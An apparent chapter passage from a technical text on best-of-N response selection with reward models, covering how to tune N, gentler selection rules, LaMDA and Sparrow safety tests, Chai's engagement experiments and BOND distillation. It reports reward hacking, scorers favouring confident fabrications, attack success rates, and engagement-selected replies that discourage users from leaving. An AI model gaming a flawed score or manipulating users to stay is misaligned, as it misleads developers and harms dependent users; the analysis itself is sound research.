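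| Unsafe responses returned, N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Only unsafe candidates passed, N = 256 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outranked the safe ones, N = 256 | 11.7% | 5.3% |

(The last two rows add up to the second, apart from rounding.)

The candidates and filter were the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. Drawing more candidates made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. In most failures at N = 256, at least one safe response had passed the filter, but an unsafe one ranked first.

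These percentages come from hostile prompts and a classifier's labels, so they are a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would see unsafe responses. Even Skywork's improvement may not continue beyond 256 candidates, because larger samples could include rarer unsafe responses with higher scores.

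## Choosing the number of candidates and gentler selection rules

The chosen response's score keeps rising as the number of candidates, N, grows, even when quality peaks and then falls, so a team can't use the score to find the peak. It has to find the right N by checking the chosen responses against something else, such as fresh human ratings or known answers. The team can also change the selection rule so that the system doesn't always return the top-scoring candidate. Such rules limit the harm from drawing too many candidates, but each has a setting that the team also needs labels to tune.

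### Tuning N with new labels

Suppose that a response's true quality equals its score percentile, except that the top 5% of responses are worthless. The average quality of the best of N is then N/(N + 1) × 0.95ᴺ⁺¹:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score percentile | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Average true quality | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

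To measure a curve like this, a team could draw 64 candidates for each of several hundred prompts, find the top-scoring response among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64, and ask people to rate those winners. Each time the pool grows fourfold, the previous winner still has the highest score a quarter of the time, so testing all four values of N takes an average of 3.25 ratings per prompt, compared with 64 if people rated every candidate.

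A few hundred prompts can't locate the peak exactly. If N = 16 and N = 64 lead to different verdicts on 20% of 300 prompts, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a gap of less than five points could be chance. But the team rarely needs the exact peak. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their results, going half the distance to the peak, measured by the square root of the KL divergence, gives 75% of the largest possible improvement. In the earlier example, where the peak was at about 1,400 candidates, 12 candidates are enough to reach that 75%. When two values of N give similar results, the smaller one is better because it takes less computation and leaves more room for error.

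### Choosing N from feedback a team already has

Many companies already have feedback on single responses, such as users' ratings, but none on best-of-N. In October 2026, Schweisthal and colleagues published a method for estimating from this feedback how well best-of-N would have done. For each prompt, the method needs one labelled response, drawn at random from the generator, and a pool of unlabelled responses.

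Comparing the labelled response's score with the scores of the unlabelled responses gives its percentile, u. Best-of-N is N × uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely to return that response as the generator is to write it. With N = 16, this weight is 7.4 for a response at the 95th percentile and 0.0005 for one at the median. Averaging the labels with these weights estimates the quality of best-of-16 without running it.

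The estimate becomes noisy as N grows, because only the few labelled responses near the top of their pools still count. In a test on grade-school maths problems, 3,973 labelled responses carried only as much information as about 25 equally weighted ones at N = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise with a second model that predicts each response's quality:

estimate = average predicted quality of the best-of-N choices + average of weight × (label − prediction)

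If the model predicts that 80% of the choices are correct, but the weighted labels average 5 points lower than its predictions, the estimate is 75%. The correction removes the model's bias, so a poor model makes the estimate noisier but not systematically wrong. At N = 256, confidence intervals from the weighted labels alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as those from the combined estimate.

A team could then choose the N with the highest estimate, but when estimates are noisy, the highest one is often highest by chance. This is the winner's curse again, applied to values of N instead of responses. The researchers' more careful rule is to calculate a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over a single draw and choose the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

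They tried both rules on values of N up to 256. With a weak reward model, OASST, the average changes in accuracy relative to a single draw were:

| Generator | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Careful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.23 points | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |

For Qwen, any selection with this scorer made results worse, so N = 1 was best. Picking the N with the highest estimate led to a harmful choice in 73% of trials, compared with 14% for the careful rule. However, the careful rule can gain less when the scorer is good. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, always drawing 256 candidates from Gemma raised accuracy by 23.71 points, while the careful rule raised it by 20.57.

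Choosing N with the second model's uncorrected predictions worked better than choosing the N with the highest corrected estimate in all six combinations of generator and reward model. The uncorrected accuracy estimates were off by up to 9.7 points, but choosing N depends on how the estimates compare with one another, so an error that is about the same for every N does no harm. The researchers fitted the second model on 3,500 separate problems with known answers, which most teams wouldn't have. In an artificial test with a worse model, using the uncorrected estimate did harm every time.

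The method is most attractive when the labels already exist. A team paying for new labels would learn more by having people rate the outputs that best-of-256 actually selects.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N chooses a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win. If candidate i has score rᵢ, the system returns it with probability:

P(i) = exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ)

This works like the temperature setting for tokens, with λ as one divided by the temperature. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the earlier LaMDA example, the candidates that passed the looser filter scored 4.10, 3.75 and 3.25. With λ = 2, a temperature of 0.5, the system returns them about 60%, 30% and 11% of the time. With λ = 10, it returns the top one 97% of the time.

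A team can also adjust λ smoothly, whereas N has to be a whole number. Khalaf and colleagues propose another way around this limit, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates for each prompt and returns the highest-scoring one. Only the average number of candidates needs tuning, and it can take any value above one. They show that when scores are uniformly distributed, the result is almost identical to the distribution with the best tradeoff between average score and divergence. The method improves efficiency but doesn't make the score more accurate.

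To tune any of these rules, they offer a procedure called HedgeTune. It takes a set of responses with both scores and true-quality labels, converts the scores to percentiles, and finds the setting at which selecting slightly harder stops improving true quality. For ordinary best-of-N, with q(u) as the average quality at percentile u, this means solving:

∫₀¹ q(u) × (1 + N ln u) × uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

In the example where the top 5% of responses are worthless, the solution is N = 3.94, which rounds to the 4 in the table. For soft best-of-N, the condition for the best λ is that score and quality have zero covariance among the returned responses. While the covariance is positive, higher-scoring responses are better on average, so raising λ helps.

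Besides helping with tuning, converting scores to percentiles reduces how often a flawed response with an extreme score is chosen. In the earlier example, flawed responses score 10 and ordinary ones score around 0. A soft choice based on raw scores with λ = 2 would still return a flawed response almost every time one is among the candidates. With percentiles and λ = 5, a flawed response among 16 candidates is chosen only about a quarter of the time. Since 15% of such sets contain one, the system returns a flawed response about 4% of the time instead of 15%.

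But ordinary best-of-4 also returns a flawed response 4% of the time, and its response scores higher than a single draw 80% of the time, compared with about 79% for this soft best-of-16. The soft rule has no advantage here over using a smaller N, and it takes four times as many draws.

Khalaf and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In one, they took 60,000 summaries of a single post and made the score misleading only for the top-scoring ones. When the score was misleading for the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 candidates upwards. Both rules used the same N, so this doesn't show that the soft rule beats ordinary best-of-N with a smaller, tuned N. In their experiments with trained reward models, tuning either λ or N avoided the decline.

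The procedure needs true-quality labels for many responses, but only once for each pair of generator and scorer. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the labels from a language model or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. This makes tuning practical, but the chosen setting is then fitted to the labeling model's judgments, including any mistakes that model shares with the scorer.

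### Limiting how much selection can favour a response

Best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the generator. In the earlier example, best-of-64 raised the share of flawed responses from 1% to 47%. A rule that let no response become more than four times as likely would return flawed ones at most 4% of the time, however many candidates the system drew.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule of this kind, called inference-time pessimism. It gives each response a weight that depends on how far its score r exceeds a cutoff c:

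weight = max(0, (r − c)/β)

The setting β controls how cautious the rule is, and the system chooses the cutoff c so that the average weight is 1. For candidates with scores of 4.10, 3.75 and 3.25, β = 0.5 gives a cutoff of 3.20 and weights of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.1, so the system picks them 60%, 37% and 3% of the time. With β = 0.2, the cutoff rises to 3.625 and the percentages become 79%, 21% and 0%.

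The full algorithm uses one batch of candidates to calculate the cutoff c. It then goes through a second batch, accepting each response with probability (r − c)/(R − c), where r is the response's score and R is the highest possible score, and returns the first response it accepts. LaMDA's weighted sum has a maximum of 5, so with a cutoff of 3.20 the system would accept a response scoring 4.10 half the time. No response becomes more than (R − c)/β times as likely as before, which is 3.6 in this case.

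Weights that rise linearly also take fewer draws than exponential ones. Rejection sampling that reproduces exponential weights exactly can take around exp(R/β) draws, which is about 22,000 when R = 5 and β = 0.5. The pessimistic rule, which uses linear weights, needs closer to R/β draws, or 10 in this example, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, which draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 64 and M = 16, it picks at random from the top four. With many candidates, the rule has the same effect as drawing responses one at a time and stopping at the first in the top 1/M. No response becomes more than about M times as likely as under the original model, and the rule needs no estimated cutoff or second batch.

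Picking at random from the four highest-scoring responses makes sense when the scorer can separate good responses from mediocre ones but can't rank the very best. If the scorer ranks those four correctly, picking at random gives a worse response on average than taking the top one.

In ordinary best-of-N, N controls both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. These two rules separate them, so a team can set β or M once and then increase N as its budget allows. Quality can still fall as N grows, but Huang and colleagues prove that with a fixed β and enough candidates, the shortfall in quality stays below a fixed limit however large N becomes.

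### Penalties and multiple scorers

Other methods change the score and then choose the top candidate as usual. Jinnai and colleagues, in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, reward candidates for resembling the others. Minimum Bayes risk means choosing the output that is closest, on average, to what the model might otherwise have written. In its basic form, the adjusted score is:

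score + β × average similarity to the other candidates

If the responses scoring 4.10, 3.75 and 3.25 have average similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, setting β = 1 gives 4.30, 4.35 and 3.95, so the second is selected. An unusual response needs a higher score to be selected, which makes sense if the scorer is least reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. With 16 candidates there are 120 pairs to compare, which takes little computation if the system converts each response into a list of numbers once and compares the lists. However, the rule favours typical answers, as ranking by likelihood did with Meena's replies about the ocean, so it can reject the best answer when that answer differs from the rest.

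A team can also average several scorers. In the earlier example where half the variation in the score was error, the best of 16 had an average quality of 1.25, against 1.77 for a perfect scorer. Averaging four scorers with independent errors raises this to 1.58. If the errors of each pair of scorers have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 1.39, and adding more such scorers cannot raise it above 1.45.

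Ranking responses by their lowest score is more cautious than ranking them by their average. Suppose three scorers give one response 4.9, 3.1 and 3.4, and another 3.8, 3.6 and 3.7. The first has the higher average, 3.80 against 3.70, but the second has the higher minimum, 3.6 against 3.1. Using the minimum protects against choosing a response that only one scorer overrates, but it can also reject a good response that only one scorer underrates.

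Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is a compromise between the two. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) developed a method of this type in *From Curiosity to Caution*. One possible measure of uncertainty is how much the scorers disagree. The two responses in the example have standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.08, so subtracting half the standard deviation gives 3.41 and 3.66, and the second response ranks first. Subtracting only a tenth would leave the first response ahead, so the size of the penalty needs tuning too.

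None of these combinations helps when all the scorers make the same mistake. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested all preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged one, so a false answer stated confidently could get a high average, a high minimum and little disagreement. Ensembles do help, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024), but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Scoring with four models also takes four times as much computation as scoring with one, unless they share layers.

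### Two theories about best-of-N

Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is not optimal even with the ideal N, while Sriraman and Block conclude that it is nearly optimal with a well-chosen N. These results don't contradict each other, because the two papers measure success and the scorer's errors differently.

Huang and colleagues measure success by average true quality, and assume that the scorer has a small mean squared error ε² on the generator's responses. They compare each rule with an ideal one that knows which responses are good. The result depends on coverage, written C, which measures how rarely the generator writes what the ideal rule would return. If the ideal rule chooses evenly among good responses that make up 5% of the generator's output, C is 1/0.05 = 20. Leaving out constants, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most:

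R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √N × ε

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The other term rises, because best-of-N can make a response N times as likely and so can multiply the mean squared error among returned responses by N. At the best N, the total shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-N can do no better. The pessimistic rule's shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε, the best rate possible for any rule. If a better scorer cut ε to an eighth, the limit on the pessimistic rule's shortfall would also fall to an eighth, but the limit for best-of-N would fall only to about a quarter.

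Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate against a single draw, with true quality deciding each contest. They measure the scorer's error as the chance that it ranks two random draws in the wrong order, with ties counted as half. With this error written as e, they prove that the shortfall of best-of-N is at most about:

N × e × log(1/e) + a term for good responses that the pool may not contain

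They also prove that no other rule can do better in general by more than a logarithmic factor. The shortfall still grows if N is too large. Their top-fraction rule replaces N with M in the growing term, so adding candidates no longer increases that term.

Quality and win rate differ most as measures of success when a few responses are far better than the rest. Suppose 90% of a generator's responses have a quality of 0.1, 9% have 0.2 and 1% have 1.0. If ties count as half a win, a system that always returns a response of quality 0.2 beats a single draw 94.5% of the time, and one that always returns a response of quality 1.0 does so 99.5% of the time. The first system's quality is 80% lower than the second's, but its win rate is only five points lower. Sriraman and Block explain that the cases used to prove best-of-N suboptimal depend on such rare, very valuable responses, which hardly affect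 win rate.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually the more natural measure. Reward models mostly learn from choices between responses, so it's unclear what a response's "true" numerical quality would be. Multiplying every score by ten also changes the squared error, but not which response best-of-N picks. The pessimistic rule does depend on the size of the scores, and they construct cases in which its shortfall in win rate is arbitrarily many times larger than that of their own rule.

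This argument suits a chatbot whose developers want people to prefer its answers. It suits safety poorly, because win rate counts a slightly dull answer and a dangerous one as one loss each. Where the size of a mistake matters, average quality is the better measure, provided the labels record how bad each mistake is. Scorers trained on absolute ratings, such as LaMDA's, also fit Huang and colleagues' assumption better than scorers trained on comparisons. For maths and other tasks with right and wrong answers, the disagreement largely disappears. Average quality and win rate then rank systems the same way, and both papers find that a tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

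A team can't use either theory to choose N, because the formulas contain quantities the team doesn't know and realistic errors make the limits too loose to be useful. A win rate can fall short by at most 1, but if a scorer misorders 10% of pairs, the first term in Sriraman and Block's limit is already 0.92 at N = 4, before multiplying by the constant. At N = 16, getting that term down to about 0.11 requires a scorer that misorders only one pair in a thousand.

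### Comparisons with a well-tuned N

The main experiment by Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic rule, with the best β for each case, with best-of-N at a fixed N of 8,192. They used four reward models and three sets of questions, with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the generator. On grade-school maths, the changes in accuracy relative to a single draw were:

| Reward model | Pessimistic rule | Best of 8,192 |
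|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6% | +4.1% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0% | +12.1% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +12.4% | +13.1% |

The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. It helped most with the weakest scorer, for which 8,192 candidates were far too many. The researchers tuned β but not N, so the table shows that the pessimistic rule is safer than best-of-N with a carelessly large N, but not that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-N with the best N was mostly either more accurate than the pessimistic rule in these experiments or needed fewer candidates. Huang and colleagues had expected little difference on questions with right and wrong answers, and suggest that their rule may have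 a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality.

A gentler rule can beat the best N in principle. Here are the results for the scorer whose top 5% of responses are worthless, with every rule at its best setting, working on percentiles, and with plenty of candidates for all but the first two:

| Rule | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.45 |
| Best of 4 | 0.62 |
| Soft best-of-N (λ = 4.5) | 0.59 |
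| Pessimistic rule (β = 0.125) | 0.65 |
| Random choice from the top third | 0.69 |

The top-third rule does best because it doesn't favour the very top of the ranking, where all the bad responses are. If the scorer made no errors, the top-third rule would average only 0.83, compared with 0.98 for best-of-64. The best rule therefore depends on where the scorer's errors are, and a team can find out where they are only by labelling responses from different parts of the ranking.

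For most teams, tuning N is the sensible place to start, since no experiment here shows a gentler rule clearly beating a well-chosen N. A limit on selection is more useful when the number of candidates varies, as it does after filtering. With M = 8, Sriraman and Block's rule returns the top candidate when two survive the filter, but picks at random from the top eight when 64 survive. Limiting selection also reduces the harm from unsafe candidates that the filter misses. In the earlier example, 0.1% of candidates were unsafe, passed the filter and outranked every safe one. If nearly all of 3,000 candidates pass the filter, choosing at random from the top sixteenth would return an unsafe response about 1.6% of the time, compared with 95% when always returning the top candidate.

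## Measuring the whole system and comparing it with training

A team has to test the finished system against simpler ones, because separate tests of the scorer, the filter and the ranking don't show whether users get better answers. The filter changes which candidates the ranking can choose from, and generating many candidates can delay the reply. The most important comparison is with a generator trained on the same scores so that it writes one better answer instead of many candidates.

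### Testing the finished system

The scorer that chose the responses can't also be used to evaluate them, because it would usually give its own choices higher scores even if its scores were random. People should judge the responses instead, without knowing which system wrote each one.

Raters who follow the same instructions as the people who labelled the training data will notice when the scorer predicts ratings badly, but they will miss mistakes that most raters share. For medical answers, the team also needs some judges who know medicine.

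The test prompts should come from outside the scorer's training data, and some should be whole conversations. Thoppilan and colleagues report that LaMDA sometimes repeatedly promised to answer a question later, or tried to end the conversation too early. A single promise to look something up is sensible, so a rater who sees only one reply would probably approve it and miss a problem that appears only over several turns.

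To find out which parts of the system help, the team runs it with each part removed, but removing only one at a time can mislead. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe with neither a trained generator nor a filter, and 1% are unsafe with either or both. Removing only the filter or only the training changes nothing, so the team might conclude that it needs neither. It also has to test the system with both removed to see that either one alone cuts the unsafe rate from 10% to 1%.

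These comparisons can require many labeled responses. If one version gives unsafe responses to 1% of ordinary prompts and another to 0.5%, the team needs about 4,700 responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. On hostile prompts, where the rates might be 20% and 10%, about 200 responses from each are enough. But a version that resists attacks better isn't necessarily safer for ordinary users, so the team should test both kinds of prompt and report the results separately.

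### LaMDA's improvement and its two causes

Thoppilan and colleagues tested quality on 1,477 short dialogues from the Meena project. Each model wrote the next reply, and crowdworkers rated it as they had rated the training data. For safety the team used 1,458 turns held out from its own collection of provocative conversations. The percentages of replies that passed were:

| | Untuned, 137 billion parameters | Tuned for quality and safety, 137 billion | Full LaMDA, 2 billion |
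|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 81.8 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 74.8 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 23.4 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 93.8 |

The gains in the middle column are far too large to be chance. Unsafe replies fell from 12.0% to 5.4%, and replies that didn't make sense fell from 19.8% to 7.2%. The last column is more surprising, because the smallest version of the full system, which was also trained to look things up, scored higher on all four measures than an untuned model almost 70 times its size.

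However, these figures don't show how much selection contributed, because the generator changed too. The team used its scorers to pick 800,000 turns from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, then trained LaMDA to write replies like them. The untuned model also selected its replies, but it ranked 16 candidates by likelihood and length instead of using a learned filter and ranking.

Two more runs would have separated the causes. In one, the tuned generator would rank its replies by likelihood. In the other, the untuned model would write the candidates and the tuned model would only score them. The second run would need two models and so lose the efficiency of self-scoring, but it would only be needed for the experiment.

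Another limit of the safety test is that its prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so it measured resistance to kinds of attack that the scorer had already seen. The quality test is better in this respect because the Meena team made it earlier for a different model.

Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers write replies, and the tuned models' replies scored higher on interestingness. The researchers warn that the crowdworkers' replies may be a weak standard, because the workers had little training and no incentive to be interesting. The models still scored well below the crowdworkers on safety.

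In a smaller test that was closer to ordinary use, crowdworkers held their own conversations with models playing either Mount Everest, answering questions about itself, or a music recommender. Other crowdworkers judged 65% of the full LaMDA system's messages helpful in the Everest role, compared with 18% of the untuned model's. In the music role, the figures were 57% and 31%. These percentages are rough because the 600 turns were split among four systems, but the differences are large. Messages had to be correct to count as helpful, so the ability to search probably explains a good part of the differences.

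### Sparrow under attack

According to DeepMind (2022), participants who tried to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded 8% of the time, and the original dialogue model broke them roughly three times as often. When people asked factual questions, they judged 78% of Sparrow's answers plausible and supported by the evidence it gave.

The drop from 24% to 8% again combines several changes, since Sparrow's developers used the scorers both to train the generator and to rerank its replies, and also gave it search results. Glaese and colleagues compared versions with and without these parts and found that reranking and reinforcement learning each improved on the prompted model and worked best together. This is consistent with training making good replies more common and reranking then picking among them. One limitation is that the same people provoked Sparrow and judged whether it had broken a rule.

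### Chai's experiments on its users

The chatbot company Chai tested selection on users of its app, where chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that draws four responses from a 6-billion-parameter generator and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model had only 124 million parameters in most tests.

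The company paid nobody for labels. It took them from three things that users did:

- Continuing the conversation. In the version that worked best, a response counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages after it.
- Retrying. A response counted as bad if the user pressed a button to replace it with another.
- Giving stars. The app asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four.

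For each test, the company randomly assigned some users to the generator with selection and others to the same generator without it. This isolates selection much better than the LaMDA figures do, and it includes any harm from slower replies. The retention test followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. Compared with no selection, the changes were:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Share of users active on day 30 |
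|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Lengthening conversations and getting users to return turned out to be different goals. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least (12.1%), while the one that avoided retries hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much (24.7%). The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance, but the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% probably isn't.

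The paper's abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer and that this raised retention by more than 30%. But the rise in retention came from a test in which conversations became 16.8% longer. The largest increase in length from selection alone in the paper's tables is 51%, with four candidates and a reward model trained on 12 million responses. Going from four candidates to 16 added about 14%, which would bring the total to 71% if the two gains multiply. All these figures are relative to a baseline that the company doesn't give. For example, if 10% of users had been active on day 30 without selection, a 30% increase would mean 13%.

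More candidates kept helping, at least up to 16. Doubling them from four to eight lengthened conversations by another 6.9% but doubled the cost of generating responses. In a separate test, an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and a delay of two seconds by 6.1%. A system that took two seconds longer to draw eight candidates would therefore lose most of the benefit, and the company stayed with four.

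The star ratings worked less well. Users gave 84% of the rated responses four stars, so the labels did little to distinguish good responses from excellent ones. A reward model that predicted whether a response would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%. One that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad responses matters more than finding the best ones, though a difference of this size between two noisy results is only moderate evidence.

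They also tested whether the reward model worked with a different generator, by running both generators with and without it:

| | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's generator | 0 (baseline) | +36.9% |
| Pygmalion | +16.4% | +54.3% |

This design is well suited to separating the effect of changing the generator from the effect of adding selection. If the two effects added up, making both changes would give 53.3%. The measured figure was 54.3%, so selection helped both generators about equally. Both generators were versions of GPT-J, so this result provides little evidence about whether the reward model would work on a very different model.

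The experiments were large and randomised, which is rare in this field. But the company ran them on its own product and didn't ask users whether they were better off. The paper is also unfinished, with the letter X in place of some numbers.

### Interest or dependence

Chai's developers assume that people talk longer to a chatbot and come back to it because they enjoy it. This is often true, but users also send more messages when they try to leave and stay because the character sounds hurt, or when they keep returning out of loneliness and feel worse each time. These conversations are also labelled as successes, so best-of-N would favour whatever kept these users talking, even if nobody wrote a manipulative reply on purpose.

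The averages could hide such users. Suppose 100 people each send 10 messages per conversation, and a new scorer raises one person's count to 510 without affecting the other 99. The average rises from 10 to 15, and the company reports that conversations are 50% longer. This example is extreme, but conversation lengths vary widely. Irvine and colleagues plot the lengths on their platform against a zeta distribution, which has a heavy tail, so a few very long conversations can greatly raise the mean.

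Retention is a little harder to distort in this way because each user counts only once, however much they write. But a user who keeps returning and wishes they could stop still counts the same as one who looks forward to the chat.

LaMDA's safety labels wouldn't catch the problem either, because raters judged one reply at a time. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that this misses harm that develops slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. A reply such as "Don't go yet, I'll miss you" breaks no rule against violence, slurs or misinformation, but it may become harmful if repeated every night for a year.

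A company could find out by adding questions to the experiments it already runs. It could randomly assign users to two versions and, after a month, ask both groups how lonely they feel, how much they see other people, and whether they would like to use the app less. It should compare the heaviest users separately, since they are the most likely to be dependent. If the version with higher retention also leaves people lonelier, its designers have a reason not to select for retention, even if every other figure has improved. If it leaves them happier, the case for engagement as a target becomes much stronger. Chai's published results are consistent with either outcome.

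At a minimum, engagement shouldn't be the only score. By filtering replies before ranking them, as LaMDA does, a company could reject those that discourage users from leaving, if it had collected labels for that behaviour.

### Training the generator on the same scores

Selection leaves the generator as it was. In reinforcement learning, the developers instead let the model write responses, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator, so that training maximises:

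average score − β × KL divergence

With a large β the model stays close to where it started, and with a small β it pursues the score harder.

Best-of-N is a special case of this. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N responses have the same distribution as those of a model trained perfectly on a particular reward with β = 1/(N − 1). Apart from a small correction for ties and repeated responses, that reward is the logarithm of a response's score percentile.

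This reward gives much more weight to differences among bad responses than among good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th is worth as much as moving from the 10th to the 100th, because each multiplies the percentile by ten. Best-of-N therefore mostly works by avoiding poor responses. The reward also depends only on the order of the scores, so one extremely high score can't dominate training as it might in ordinary reinforcement learning. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make reward hacking less likely. But if a confident fabrication is ranked above every true answer, its percentile is as misleading as its score.

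Because best-of-N is the solution to a training problem, developers can train a model to imitate it and then draw only one response per prompt. The simplest way is to draw N responses to each of many prompts, keep the highest-scoring response to each, and train the model on those. LaMDA's training on 800,000 selected turns was similar, except that the turns came from existing dialogue rather than from the model.

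Training on winners gives the model some probability of writing every kind of winner, but it may also spread probability over mediocre responses in between. The reverse method rewards the model's own responses when best-of-N would be likely to return them. The model then tends to concentrate on a few kinds of winner and can lose variety. BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, uses an equal mixture of the two methods. In a test on summarising news articles with N = 8, the mixture came close to the best-of-N distribution by both measures, while each method alone did well on only one.

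BOND also avoids drawing a large number of responses, N, for each prompt. Choosing the better of two responses from a model that already imitates best-of-2 gives the same result as best-of-4 from the original model. Each further round doubles N, so ten rounds are equivalent to choosing among 1,024 responses. For each prompt, the practical version draws one response from the model in training and two from an anchor, which is a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions. The model learns to write the better of the anchor's two responses, and is penalized for its own response only if it scores below both.

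Sessa and colleagues describe BoNBoN, a method from the same year, as training the model on the best of N responses and on pairs of the best and worst responses, so that the model also learns what to avoid. BoNBoN does not use the repeated rounds.

On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, Sessa and colleagues compared BOND with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, at four values of β. BOND scored higher than REINFORCE did at any of the four values for the same divergence, and it didn't require choosing β in advance. But the scores came from the same reward model that both methods used in training, so the comparison shows that BOND raises the score efficiently but doesn't show whether people prefer its answers. Google used the method for Gemma 1.1 and several other released models, so it works at a practical scale.

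### What training saves and what it gives up

Training takes a lot of computation once, but it avoids the extra computation that selection needs for every answer. Suppose a team trains with BOND for 10,000 steps of 128 prompts, with three responses per prompt. That makes 3.84 million responses, and if adjusting the model takes as much computation again, the total is equivalent to generating about 7.7 million. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per answer, so it would use more computation than training after about 510,000 answers. With best-of-4, this would take about 2.6 million answers. A popular chatbot could reach either number within days, while a research team that needs 5,000 good answers would fall far short of both.

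A trained model also replies faster and can show its text as it writes.

But a team that trains the model instead of filtering its outputs loses flexibility. If users complain that a chatbot refuses too often, the team can lower a filter's threshold or change the weight on sensibleness the same afternoon, and reverse the change if it makes things worse. With a trained model, the team can restore an earlier version, but it has to train again to undo one effect of the training and keep the others. A filter can also enforce a new safety rule as soon as someone has labelled enough examples, even on a generator that the team can't modify because another company runs it.

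Training can change behaviour much further than selection can. If 0.1% of the generator's responses have some desirable feature, best-of-16 can return one at most 1.6% of the time. Ten rounds of training the generator to imitate its own best-of-2 output could raise its rate to 64%, if the scorer always ranked the feature first and the training worked perfectly. If a model hardly ever does what its developers want, selecting from a reasonable number of candidates will rarely find a good response, so training is the only practical option of the two.

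The same arithmetic applies to faults. If 0.1% of responses contain a confidently worded made-up claim, and the scorer ranks those responses first, such claims would appear in 1.6% of best-of-16 answers and 64% of the trained model's answers.

### A flawed score in training

Training also makes a scorer harder to test than selection does. In best-of-N, every candidate comes from the original generator, so a team can test its scorer on exactly the kind of response it will score. Training changes what the generator writes. After thousands of steps, the responses may be longer, more confident or stranger than any in the scorer's training data, and the scorer's earlier test results no longer apply. This may be why *RewardBench 2* scores predicted best-of-N results much better than results after training.

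Gao and colleagues compared reranking with reinforcement learning, using the same small reward models and scoring both with the same gold model. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the reward model's score kept rising. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further, in KL divergence, for the same improvement. A given KL divergence therefore means different things for the two methods, which makes it a poor basis for deciding which is safer. It is better to compare their peaks in quality, and the team needs independent labels to find the peak with either method.

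Finding the peak is easier with selection, because a team can compare several values of N on one set of candidates. With training, the team has to save copies of the model along the way and have people rate new responses from each.

### When to select, train or do both

Selection is better while the score is still changing, when the system answers few prompts, or when the team cannot access the generator's weights. It also suits tasks where something other than the generator, such as the regression tests that Anthropic ran on candidate patches, can check a finished response. Training is better once the team has tested the score thoroughly, when the system must answer millions of prompts quickly, or when the team wants behaviour that the original generator rarely produces.

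Many systems both train the generator and filter its outputs, as LaMDA and Sparrow did. Filtering works much better when training has already made unsafe candidates rare. In the earlier example, 9.5% of the outputs that passed the filter were unsafe when half the candidates were unsafe, but only 0.55% were when 5% of the candidates were unsafe. The filter also protects against problems that training didn't fix. Sensitive uses need this protection, since Sparrow still broke its rules in 8% of attacks after training.

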